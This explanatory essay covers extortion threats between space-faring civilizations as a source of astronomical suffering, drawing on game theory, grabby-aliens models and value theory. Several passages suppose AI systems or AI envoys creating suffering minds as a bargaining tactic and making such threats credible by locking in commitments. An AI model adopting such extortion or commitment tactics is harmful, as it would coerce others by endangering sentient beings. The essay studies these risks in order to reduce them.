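# Threats and Extortion Between Space-Faring Civilizations as a Source of Astronomical Suffering

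## What is a threat to create suffering, and where did the worry come from?

A threat to create suffering is an attempt to get something from another party by committing to create suffering minds unless that party complies. Suppose two civilizations have each settled many star systems. Civilization A wants more galaxies and doesn't care how other minds fare. Civilization B cares a great deal about sentient beings (those able to feel pleasure or pain), wherever they live. A tells B that it will build computers running billions of minds in agony unless B hands over three galaxies. A has no other use for these minds, and threatens to create them because B would give up a lot to prevent it.

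Some researchers who prioritize reducing suffering think cases like this could be among the worst things in the long-term future. Nobody has observed such a case. The literature is small and mostly theoretical, and much of it comes from people who have worked at a single institute. Its vocabulary comes largely from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

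### Threats, warnings and wars

A threat is a commitment by one party (A, the threatener) to do something harmful to another (B, the target) unless B complies. The harmful act must be one that A would not otherwise do. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or concessions. If A threatens to create suffering minds and B refuses, A executes the threat by building them.

B will give in only if it believes A's threat, and it has some reason to doubt it, because building the minds would use A's energy and materials and gain A nothing once B has refused. So A needs a credible commitment, which means binding its future conduct in a way that B has good reason to believe. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, describes two ways to do this. The threatener can convince the target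 that it has removed its own option of backing down, for example by building machines that start on a timer and that it cannot switch off. Or it can convince the target that it has arranged a heavy penalty for itself if it backs down.

A warning differs from a threat because it doesn't change what the speaker plans to do. If A tells B that a star B plans to settle is about to explode, B is better off. If A says it will shoot at ships entering its own systems, that is also a warning, provided A would have shot at them anyway.

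War is more similar to this kind of threat. In Clifton's model of two countries disputing a territory worth *d*, a country that wins with probability *p* and loses *c* by fighting has an expected gain of *pd − c*. Fighting may be worthwhile if the odds are good and the losses are low, because the winner gets the territory. Carrying out a threat wins no such prize. Like war, it is wasteful, since the threatener uses resources to do the harm and may also face retaliation. War and threats can also occur together. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) suggests that parties to an escalating war might threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield.

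### A small payoff table

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that represent how much each party likes an outcome. The payoffs below are Clifton's, with A as the threatener and B as the target. A decides whether to commit to a threat, and B decides how it will respond if threatened.

| | A threatens | A does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **B gives in** | B: −5, A: 5 | B: 0, A: 0 |
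| **B refuses** | B: −10, A: −2 | B: 0, A: 0 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria, meaning neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the top left, B would fall from −5 to −10 by refusing, and A would give up 5 by staying quiet. In the bottom right, A would lose 2 by threatening a target that refuses, and B would gain nothing by changing its policy. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the parties will reach. If A aims for the first and B aims for the second, they end up in the bottom left, where A carries out the threat.

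A may have reason to threaten B without being confident that B will give in. If B gives in with probability *q*, A's expected payoff from threatening is 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Clifton's numbers are illustrative, so this is not an estimate of any real threshold. In general, the less A would lose by carrying out the threat relative to the prize, the smaller the chance of surrender needed to make the threat worthwhile.

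A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the executed threat to either equilibrium is a Pareto improvement because both A and B gain. The executed threat is therefore a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. Moving from B's surrender to a world without threats is not a Pareto improvement, because A would lose its 5. This is a large part of why extortion is hard to eliminate by agreement.

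The last term is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Before A commits itself, both would keep what they have, at 0 each. A's commitment changes this to −2 for A and −10 for B, making A's own fallback slightly worse in order to make B's much worse. B is now better off giving up 5 in return for nothing, which would have been absurd before.

### What would the threatener have done otherwise?

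All of this assumes that A and B stood at 0 and 0 before A said anything. A could word its demand as an offer to leave those minds unbuilt in exchange for three galaxies, which would read like any other purchase. It still counts as a threat because of the baseline, meaning what A would have done if it had nothing to gain from B. In this case, A would not have built the minds.

The same words describe a trade if A would have caused the suffering anyway. Say A has been running simulations for its own scientific purposes, in enough detail that the creatures inside them suffer, and B offers three galaxies if A will stop. B gives up as much as before and averts the same suffering, but now A gives up research that it valued, and both sides end up better off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives everyday examples of such moral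 trade, such as paying to set a caged bird free or buying a plot in the Amazon to save it from clearing. A landowner who already planned to clear the plot is offering a trade, while one who prepares to clear it only after hearing that a rich conservationist is in town is closer to an extortionist, though the two might write the conservationist identical letters. Some cases are mixed, such as a dealer who catches some birds for pet owners and others because kind people pay to release them.

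It is not obvious which baseline to use, either. Comparing A's behavior with what A would have done with no hope of payment correctly separates threats from trades. If A would build suffering minds only to extract payment, it is making a threat, but if A already runs research simulations for its own purposes, paying it to stop is a trade. Comparing the world with one in which A never existed would not separate them, because B would prefer that world in both cases. The Forethought essay observes that a threatened party will probably see things as worse than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not it pays, but does not offer this as a definition. The first baseline is hard to apply because nobody can observe what A would have done, and A has every reason to insist that it was going to build the minds anyway.

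Whether withholding something good is a threat also depends on what the party would otherwise have done. If A withholds a useful discovery until B pays, this is a threat if A was otherwise going to share it, and an offer to sell if A was not.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a safeguard that would switch on only when someone makes a threat, which requires a way of detecting threats. Trade is positive-sum, meaning both sides can gain from it, while Baumann describes threats as negative-sum but still calls telling the two apart "quite difficult".

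Existing law offers only limited help in defining these threats. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* notes that most legal systems punish blackmail and recognize duress, where someone signs a contract with no reasonable alternative. But the law of blackmail typically rests on harm to the victim, and no legal system draws the line in a way that rules out every threat that destroys value. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The gap could instead exist because legislators have had little reason to consider someone who threatens to harm third parties merely because the target cares about them.

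### Where threats fit among s-risks

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require that the suffering be severe and vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. Humans kill roughly 70 billion land animals a year for meat, many of them after miserable lives in factory farms. Even that is not an s-risk in Baumann's typology, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than current suffering. Because the definition concerns the amount of suffering and not the balance of good and bad, a future in which most lives are happy could still contain an s-risk if the unhappy fraction were large enough in absolute numbers.

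Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of someone pursuing a goal efficiently, when nobody cares enough about the suffering to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming causes suffering this way today, and simulations run for science or entertainment could do so in the future. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals leading painful lives on many planets. (If humans had carried the animals there, the s-risk would be incidental.) In an agential s-risk, an agent causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred between groups and excessive punishment.

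Threats belong with the agential kind, though they don't fit Baumann's typology neatly. It describes an agent that "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm", which fits a sadist better than a threatener, who would much rather the target gave in and intends the harm only as a means, in case the target refuses. DiGiovanni's wording in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* suits threats better because it requires only that an intelligent being cause the suffering intentionally. DiGiovanni also notes that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise might create suffering as a tactic, even if none of them valued it for its own sake.

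Nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from threats. Baumann calls the examples in the typology informed guesses and says that all of them together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest being ones nobody has thought of.

### How the idea developed

The strategic part of the argument comes from the Cold War. Clifton's agenda cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on how a party can make its commitments credible and Daniel Ellsberg's 1968 work on coercive threats, both of which were about people and states.

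Concern about suffering in space had a separate origin. Brian Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents, setting aside happiness and any compromises between people with different values. Its scenarios are the spread of wild animals, simulations containing sentient creatures, computer subroutines that suffer, and surprises nobody can yet imagine; they do not include extortion.

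Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly connected the two concerns. Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside a computer, such as simulated humans whom an AI studies and then destroys, and mentioned that an AI might also mistreat such minds, or threaten to, as blackmail. The Foundational Research Institute, a group focused on reducing suffering and now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, later made such threats a research topic. Carl Shulman had argued that if future civilizations devote resources to producing either intense pleasure or intense suffering, even a weak tendency towards benevolence would tip the total towards pleasure. Sotala and Gloor, who both worked at the institute, replied that someone might produce suffering deliberately, to extort those who care about preventing it. Other people's benevolence would then be a reason to create suffering,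 so it would no longer reliably tip the total towards pleasure.

In posts from 2017 and 2018, Baumann treated threats as a subject in their own right and proposed surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an added goal that is meant to draw threats away from what one really cares about, and that does no harm if thwarted. Baumann credits Caspar Oesterheld with bringing up the idea in conversation. In a research agenda two years later, Clifton listed both extortion and war as ways in which powerful AI systems, or people using them, might fail to cooperate. Clifton also suggested studying real cases, including ransomware, hostage-taking, extortion rackets and nuclear deterrence, but questioned how much these would reveal about dealings between AI systems.

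In 2025 the topic reached general longtermist writing, which is about improving the very long-run future and has no special focus on suffering. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill described threats as a danger that could undo much of the benefit of trade between groups with different values. They point readers to two existing discussions, a preface to Clifton's agenda and Baumann's post on surrogate goals, and say they have not looked into the issue much themselves, despite its importance.

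The reading list is short partly because researchers are deliberately cautious. According to the Forethought essay, learning about threats can itself make threats more likely, so people who work on them are reluctant to circulate their findings. Clifton's agenda includes a similar warning about its own programme, that a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more frequent and more effective. The caution seems reasonable, but it makes the field hard for outsiders to judge. Private work gets little outside criticism, and readers who find a gap in the published argument cannot tell whether unpublished work addresses it.

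## Would civilizations in space ever be in a position to threaten each other?

A civilization can make demands only of civilizations its messages can reach. (Threats between parties that never make contact come up later, with refusal policies.) Two civilizations could end up within reach of each other if they arose on different planets and expanded until they met, or if a single civilization spread out from its home planet and split into independent powers. Nobody has observed either case, so the evidence is indirect.

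### Expanding until they meet

The best-known estimate of when expanding civilizations would meet comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, a civilization is grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it takes over, and keeps them unless another grabby civilization displaces it. No civilization like ours can arise inside those regions. The model has three parameters for grabby civilizations: how steeply their chance of appearing rises over time, how common they are overall, and how fast they expand.

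The first parameter is a power, *n*. In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has appeared at a given place by time *t* after the Big Bang is (*t*/*k*)*ⁿ*, as long as no other has taken the place first. The power comes from the "hard steps" theory that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Carter supposed that life has to get through several steps before it becomes intelligent, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Doubling the available time doubles the chance of success if there is one such step, and multiplies it by 2⁶, or 64, if there are six.

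Earth's history gives a rough idea of the number of steps. On the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps and the time left over all have the same average length. About 1.1 billion years remain of Earth's 5.4-billion-year habitable window, or about a fifth, which suggests four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, and the same calculation with that figure gives twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

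The second parameter, *k*, sets how common grabby civilizations are, and the only data point for estimating it is today's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of where and when grabby civilizations start. If they typically start about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, *k* can be estimated to within a factor of about two, although a single example is weak evidence for that estimate.

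The model infers the speed of expansion from the fact that astronomers see no grabby civilizations. Given the other two parameters, these civilizations should already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and most of their regions visible from Earth would look larger than the full moon. The model can explain why we see none if they expand almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. They would then have already reached most of the places from which they could be seen, leaving nobody like us there to observe them. On this reasoning, they expand at more than half the speed of light.

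With all three parameters set, Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants, if they expand too, would meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, that is a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years, which puts the home planets of two neighbors very roughly half a billion to three billion light years apart. The model does not cover what happens at the border, where the two sides might fight or keep the peace.

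### Are there any neighbors to meet?

The argument for grabby civilizations is that they would explain why humanity appeared so early. If advanced life has to pass several hard steps, and planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, then more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilizations would set a deadline, because a civilization can find the universe empty only if it appears before others fill it.

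Tristan Cook tested this argument in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), using wide uncertainty ranges for how hard it is for life to develop, how habitable planets are and how fast civilizations expand. The answer depended mostly on anthropics, the study of what to conclude from the fact that one exists. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which favors worlds containing many observers like you. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked only from the observers who actually exist in some group, which favors worlds where you are typical of that group.

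Using SIA, Cook found a less than 0.1 percent chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Using SSA, with all civilizations at about our stage as the reference class, he found a chance of about 85 percent, ranging from 64 to 92 percent depending on the starting assumption about how hard it is for life to develop. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA with the same reference class, so Cook's result contradicts theirs.

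Cook suspects an error in the original paper. To estimate the number of hard steps, Hanson and colleagues compare Earth only with planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth does. To show that humanity is early, they compare it with all advanced life on all planets. But if there are many hard steps and some planets last for a trillion years, nearly all advanced life should arise on the long-lived planets, so finding ourselves on a short-lived one is evidence against that combination. Anyone who uses the larger group for both comparisons should conclude that there are few hard steps or that the long-lived planets are barren. In either case, humanity is no longer so early, and there is less need for grabby civilizations as an explanation. The objection seems right that both comparisons should use the same group, though it does not affect the result under SIA.

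In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden worked out how much of space other civilizations would claim if SIA is right. Our existence favors worlds where civilizations are common, while the absence of visitors rules out worlds where they are very common. Together, these leave a narrow range centered on about 4 intergalactic civilizations for every 100 million billion Earth-like planets. Finnveden then simulated civilizations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light. On average, others had already taken 95 percent of the space that ships from Earth could reach by the time the ships got there. Others would eventually have reached about two thirds of the remaining 5 percent. Under different assumptions about planets and speeds, that two-thirds share ranged from roughly 50 to 80 percent. If SIA is right, an expanding Earth would therefore have neighbors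 almost everywhere.

Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Astronomical evidence about planets around long-lived stars would help. Cook found that if it is certain that these planets can support advanced life, we are more likely to have neighbors than to be alone, even under SSA.

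The most common criticism of the grabby aliens model concerns the hard steps. Mills and colleagues, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), question whether hard steps are needed to explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable window. They propose an alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable outcome, but they don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, the dates and distances above lose much of their basis. But an easier path to intelligence would, other things equal, mean more civilizations, so neighbors would not necessarily be less likely.

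*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models expansion without hard steps. It assumes that waves of expansion start in galaxies at a constant rate from a given date, and that each wave travels at a constant speed. If *X* is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already taken is 1 − *e*⁻*ˣ*, which passes one half when *X* is about 0.7. Assuming waves could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of all galaxies would be taken today if one galaxy in a million had ever started a wave at a tenth of the speed of light, or one in a billion at close to the speed of light. Expanding civilizations could therefore have neighbors even if expansion is very rare, but the calculation is not evidence that any civilization has expanded.

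*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a separate doubt, arguing that AI-run industry could spread without the large visible changes that the grabby aliens model assumes. Hanson and colleagues accept that in such a case we could not infer from the empty sky how fast civilizations expand. Slower expansion would put neighbors closer together, since halving the speed in their model halves the average distance between them.

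### One origin, several powers

The second route is conflict between colonies from Earth. In *Space Exploration and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argued that these colonies would become dangerous to one another. Torres built on Thomas Hobbes's claim that people with no common government fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument in steps: avoiding catastrophic war in space would take an authority that could keep order, nobody could build one, and so anyone who colonizes space has to accept the possibility of such a war.

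Two of Torres's reasons for the middle step matter here. First, isolated colonies would adapt to different conditions and alter their own biology until they became separate species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. Second, the distances between them would be too great for shared institutions or even reliable communication. States on Earth often keep the peace without a world government, which some scholars credit to democracy or trade. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democratic or trade with each other.

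Danaher thinks isolation would make conflict less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely talk have little to fight about, and Danaher asks why anyone should care what neighbors 200 light years away are doing. This is a good argument against expecting a war over resources, but a weaker one against expecting extortion. Civilization B cares about sentient beings wherever they live, so it does care what its neighbors are doing, and A can use that concern to threaten it.

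In a longer reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression, territoriality and favoritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve that way would lose them. Goals and ideologies could still clash, but Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who expect war to result. This does little to rule out extortion, which does not require aggressive instincts. In the payoff table from Clifton's agenda, A threatens B because it expects to gain 5.

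Ćirković also argues that plunder between stars would not be worthwhile. An attacker would have to send an expedition across enormous distances, while the defenders could concentrate their forces and, if desperate, destroy whatever the attacker came for. Billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. This is a strong argument against wars of conquest, but A does not have to invade anyone to threaten suffering. It can use its own territory and materials to build the minds it threatens to make suffer. The undefended stars do make extortion less attractive, since A has little reason to extort galaxies from others while unclaimed ones are within reach, but this effect would weaken as the unclaimed ones ran out.

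Ćirković objects that Torres treats all colonization alike, regardless of distance. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between nearby stars, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have at least some of the effects Torres describes. If so, distance alone would not break up a civilization until it had spread across much of a galaxy. But Ćirković also expects future technology to produce just as much diversity on Earth. In that case, rival powers might already be independent when they left Earth, without a long period of drifting apart.

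### What distance does to a threat

Suppose civilizations A and B have home planets 500 million light years apart, near the short end of the range for neighbors in the grabby aliens model. If A demands three galaxies, the message takes 500 million years to reach B, and B's answer takes another 500 million years to return. Each round of bargaining therefore takes a billion years, or somewhat longer because the universe is expanding. Fewer than fourteen such rounds would fit into the history of the universe so far.

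The delay also affects how A can set up the threat. Suppose A builds machines that will start creating suffering minds when a timer runs out, and A can stop them only if B's surrender arrives first. If A sets the timer to 900 million years, the machines will start before any surrender could arrive, so B has no reason to give in. A's deadline has to allow for the full round trip. B also has to decide based on news that is 500 million years old, and A may have changed its mind or ceased to exist since sending it.

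Back-and-forth bargaining between the home planets is therefore nearly useless. Each side can only set a policy in advance for what it will demand, what it will concede and how it will respond to threats. A later section on commitment races discusses which side gains by setting its policy first.

The situation is different at the frontiers. Suppose A and B start expanding at the same time, both at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, their frontiers meet halfway after 500 million years, just as the first light from B's expansion reaches A's home planet. If they expand any faster, as Hanson and colleagues think likely, the frontiers meet before either home planet knows that the other side exists. Instructions from home about B would arrive far too late, so the agents at the frontier need to have a policy before they leave.

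Once these agents arrive, two outposts 10 light years apart can exchange a demand and an answer in 20 years, whereas asking home for guidance takes 500 million years. A's agents could also build their machines where B's agents can see them, which would be more convincing than a description sent from another galaxy.

Civilizations that are far enough apart cannot bargain, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies apart ever faster. Finnveden estimates that travel between separate groups of galaxies will become impossible about 100 billion years from now. Well before then, some civilizations will be able to send a message but never receive a reply. Cook suggests that trade might be limited to the region from which a reply could return. The same limit would apply to demands for payment.

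### Why it matters whether AI is in charge

A threat with a deadline a billion years away has little force if the threatener's goals drift. B would have to believe that whoever governs A by then will still want three galaxies and still be willing to create suffering to get them. No human institution gives B reason to believe this. An AI system might, if it could preserve its goals and repair itself indefinitely. Cook thinks humanity will probably hand control of the future to such a system, intentionally or not, and that this may lock in the system's values, its way of making decisions and some of its commitments.

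Stable goals would have the opposite effect on the second route. If a single AI system governed all of Earth's colonies and kept its goals the same everywhere, the colonies would not become rivals, and the system would be the kind of authority that Torres thinks nobody could build. Rivals could still arise if several AI systems with different goals left Earth separately, because their goals would stay different.

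AI systems could also send exact copies of themselves as envoys. Ćirković cites an example from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds running on computers send copies of themselves on intergalactic journeys using few resources, and later merge with the copies that are willing. Ćirković uses it to argue that such minds would have little to fight over. But copying would also solve A's problem of delegation, because an envoy with the same goals and way of reasoning would decide much as A would if it were there. Millions of years of separate experience might still change the copy, unless its design prevents this. If B captured a copy, B might be able to run it and find out what A would really settle for.

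Sometimes A might want to prove that it will carry out a threat, and an AI envoy might be able to do this in a way a human leader cannot, by showing B its own program so that B could check whether it has any way of backing down. It is unclear whether this would work, because B would have to make sure that the program it was shown is the one in control and that no hidden second system could overrule it. The distance would help make A's threat credible, since an order from home to call it off would take 250 million years to reach the border.

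## Why would a civilization threaten suffering, and how much could result?

Once A can reach B with a demand, it has to choose what to threaten. It wants an act that B would give up a lot to prevent and that A could carry out with few resources. A doesn't care how other minds fare, so it would be as willing to wreck B's stars or ruin a region of space that B finds beautiful as to cause suffering. But if B cares about sentient beings wherever they live, mass-producing minds in agony may meet A's criteria better than any other threat.

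A footnote in the Forethought essay briefly makes this leverage argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy something the target values, or to withhold something good, because they think a threatener can generally get more leverage for the same sacrifice by causing harm. They don't explain why harm gives more leverage, but one likely reason is that the other threats are more limited. A can destroy only what B already has, and must get past B's defenses to do it. A can withhold only the good it would otherwise have done. But A can keep building suffering minds at home for as long as it has energy and materials.

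Many people's moral views would also make threats of suffering more effective than offers of happiness at very large scales. DiGiovanni notes a common view that one more miserable life is equally bad however many already exist, while extra happy lives add less and less value. If B thinks this way, A's offers to create happy minds would become less persuasive as the numbers grew, but its threats to create suffering minds would not.

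### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that digital minds can suffer, that A can make them cheaply, and that B cares about them and A knows it.

Whether digital minds can suffer is an open question. DiGiovanni calls the idea philosophically controversial and says it depends on how the minds work and which theory of consciousness is right. But the threat can work if B merely thinks it likely enough that they can suffer. If B puts the chance at one in ten and weighs risks by their expected size, A can make up for the doubt by threatening ten times as many minds. B could then give in to prevent suffering that was never possible. If the minds couldn't suffer and B refused, A would carry out the threat and nobody would be hurt.

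A could also threaten to make animals suffer, since their capacity to suffer is much less in doubt. This threat would be weaker because life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off, as Tomasik points out in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Computers built around a star could use far more of it.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) has the most detailed discussion of how much energy it would take to produce suffering. It distinguishes minds built to do a job, whose feelings are incidental, from minds built to feel as good or as bad as possible. The second kind might produce orders of magnitude more experience per unit of energy. The human body gives a rough idea of the gap. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction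 of that part goes to experiences at peak intensity. Nobody has built either kind of mind, so the size of the gap is a guess.

Severe pain seems much easier to bring about than bliss, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz, crediting Carl Shulman, suggest may be an accident of evolution. A single injury can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal can add as many, so pain had to be the stronger signal. Pleasures also fade, because an animal that enjoyed eating forever would never stop. A designer of digital minds could leave such features out, and bliss might then take no more resources to produce than agony. A would still have leverage, which only requires that suffering take few resources to produce compared with what A is asking for.

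The last premise is that B cares about others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz take seriously the worry that competition will remove concern for others from future agents. Human altruism probably evolved as a shortcut to cooperation in small groups, and an agent that can calculate exactly when cooperation benefits it doesn't need the shortcut. They answer with the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that competition over long periods favors patience more than selfishness. A patient altruist will gather resources as eagerly as anyone, because it can do more good with them later. Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts that it proves much, since humane values have only mild control over the world today. If his pessimism is right, civilizations like B will be rare, and A will seldom find one to threaten in this way.

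B's conduct would probably reveal its concern even if B tried to hide it. Some altruists hope that humanity will one day send probes to other planets to relieve the suffering of wild animals there, and a civilization that did this would show what it cares about. Secrecy would also prevent B from paying A to treat A's digital workers well, because to make the offer B has to reveal that it minds how they are treated. A can use the same information to make a threat.

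### Compassion as a weakness

If the premises hold, compassionate civilizations are more vulnerable to threats, and they may also be less willing to make them. A compassionate civilization could not use suffering to frighten one that doesn't mind it. It could threaten to destroy the other's galaxies, but if sentient beings lived there, it would be threatening beings it wants to protect.

Extortion would then tend to move resources from those who care about suffering to those who don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly conclude in the Forethought essay that people who hold the correct moral view, whatever it turns out to be, may be less likely to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carries out a threat. The transfer alone is bad for someone who wants to reduce suffering, because B might have used those galaxies to prevent suffering elsewhere.

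In a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik suggests that humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, which would make our descendants more vulnerable to threats of suffering. One reason he gives is that humans are much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, though he concedes that some causes of this empathy, such as trade, might operate in any technological civilization. The other is that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. That explains why humans would approve of human values, but it is poor evidence that other civilizations are less empathetic.

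The asymmetry is only a tendency. The more compassionate B is, the more it would lose if A carried out the threat, but B could still have a firm policy of never giving in. B might also make threats if it thought they would prevent enough suffering. For example, it might threaten A's territory to make A shut down painful experiments, and accept some risk of having to follow through.

### How threats could undo the gains from trade

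Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats in a Forethought essay on how the future could turn out very well. They doubt that most people will ever converge on the right moral view and act on it, and they place more hope in trade between groups that disagree. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar world, and a small minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by making contracts unbreakable and finding bargains with almost no effort.

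Better tools for commitment would help extortionists as well as traders, because both need contracts that nobody can break. If nobody prevents the threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing, according to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay.

How much value would be lost depends on which theory of value is correct, particularly on whether there is a limit to how good things can get. On an unbounded view, there is no limit. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of an earlier essay in the same series, gives total utilitarianism as an example, because enough happy people can raise the total to any height. On a bounded view, further good things add almost no value past some point, because total value has a ceiling.

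Bounded views also differ in how they combine good and bad. In some, the ceiling applies to the good minus the bad. In others, good and bad count separately, so good things stop adding value at the ceiling while bad things keep subtracting it, perhaps down to a floor. The verdicts below come from the Forethought essay, assuming that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of all resources. A "mostly great" future is one that achieves most of the value it could have.

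| Theory of value | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ceiling; subtract bad from good first; bad not much heavier than good | Mostly great future likely |
| Ceiling; subtract bad from good first; bad much heavier | Mostly great future unlikely |
| Ceiling; count separately; floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Zero at best |
| Ceiling; count separately; no floor, or a much deeper one | Probably worse than nothing |
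| No ceiling; bad not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No ceiling; bad much heavier | Mostly great future unlikely |

How much threats reduce the value of the future depends heavily on how a theory of value counts good and harm. As a toy example, suppose a thousandth of all resources, used well, is enough to reach a ceiling of +1. Threats take 1 percent of resources, the other 99 percent go to good uses, and a unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If we subtract the harm from the good before applying the ceiling, the net good is 98 percent of resources, or 980 times what the ceiling requires, so the future is as good as it can be. If we count good and harm separately, the good reaches +1, but the harm is ten times what it takes to reach a floor of −1, so the total is 0. Without a floor, the harm counts as −10 and the total is −9.

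The example also suggests that the second row of the table is too simple. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, and bad things weigh 90 times as much as good, the net good is 99 − 90, or 9 percent of resources. That is still 90 times the amount needed to reach the ceiling. At a weight of 100, the total is negative. On this view, threats do almost no damage until the weighted bad nearly equals the good, and slightly more bad than that eliminates all the net value.

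Unbounded views also have a problem that has little to do with threats. If each of two groups gets twice the value from twice the resources, both want everything, and they usually have little to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask how much the correct view would control before any trading. Their rough guess is that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists would make up about ten in *N* of the people whose wants grow in step with resources. With one altruist per thousand people, that is 1 percent, and extortion would reduce this already small share. If someone could reliably prevent threats, unbounded views would be the only ones in the table on which compromise and trade still fell short of a mostly great future. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a serious effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

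### How small a share could cancel the rest?

The simplest case is a view without a ceiling, on which good and bad just add up. Let a unit of resources produce +1 when someone uses it well and −*k* when someone uses it to carry out a threat. If threats take a share *f* of all resources, the total is

(1 − *f*) − *kf* = 1 − (1 + *k*)*f*,

which is zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*).

| Harm per unit, compared with good (*k*) | Share of resources at which the total is zero |
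|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Forethought considers a case in which threats use 1 percent of resources. If good and bad weigh the same, the future's total value falls from 1 to 0.98. If bad weighs 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future as a whole is slightly worse than nothing.

The number *k* combines a moral judgment with a physical fact. Someone might think that a minute of agony outweighs ten minutes of equally intense happiness, and find that agony takes a tenth of the energy to produce. Neither assumption is extreme, but together they give a *k* of 100. If Shulman's point about designed minds is right and agony takes as much energy as bliss, *k* for the same person is only 10. On the strictest suffering-focused views, which DiGiovanni describes as giving suffering absolute priority, no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering, so the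 formula doesn't apply. Executed threats would then make the future worse than an empty one, however small their share.

One percent of the Milky Way's stars is at least a billion. In the grabby aliens model, a civilization ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, 1 percent of its territory would contain between 100 trillion and 30 quadrillion stars. Even one star like the sun could power about 2 × 10²⁵ minds, if A captured all its light and each mind needed as much power as a human brain. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a brain runs on about 20. That many minds is more than 100 trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. An executed threat could therefore be an s-risk while barely changing the balance of good and bad in the universe.

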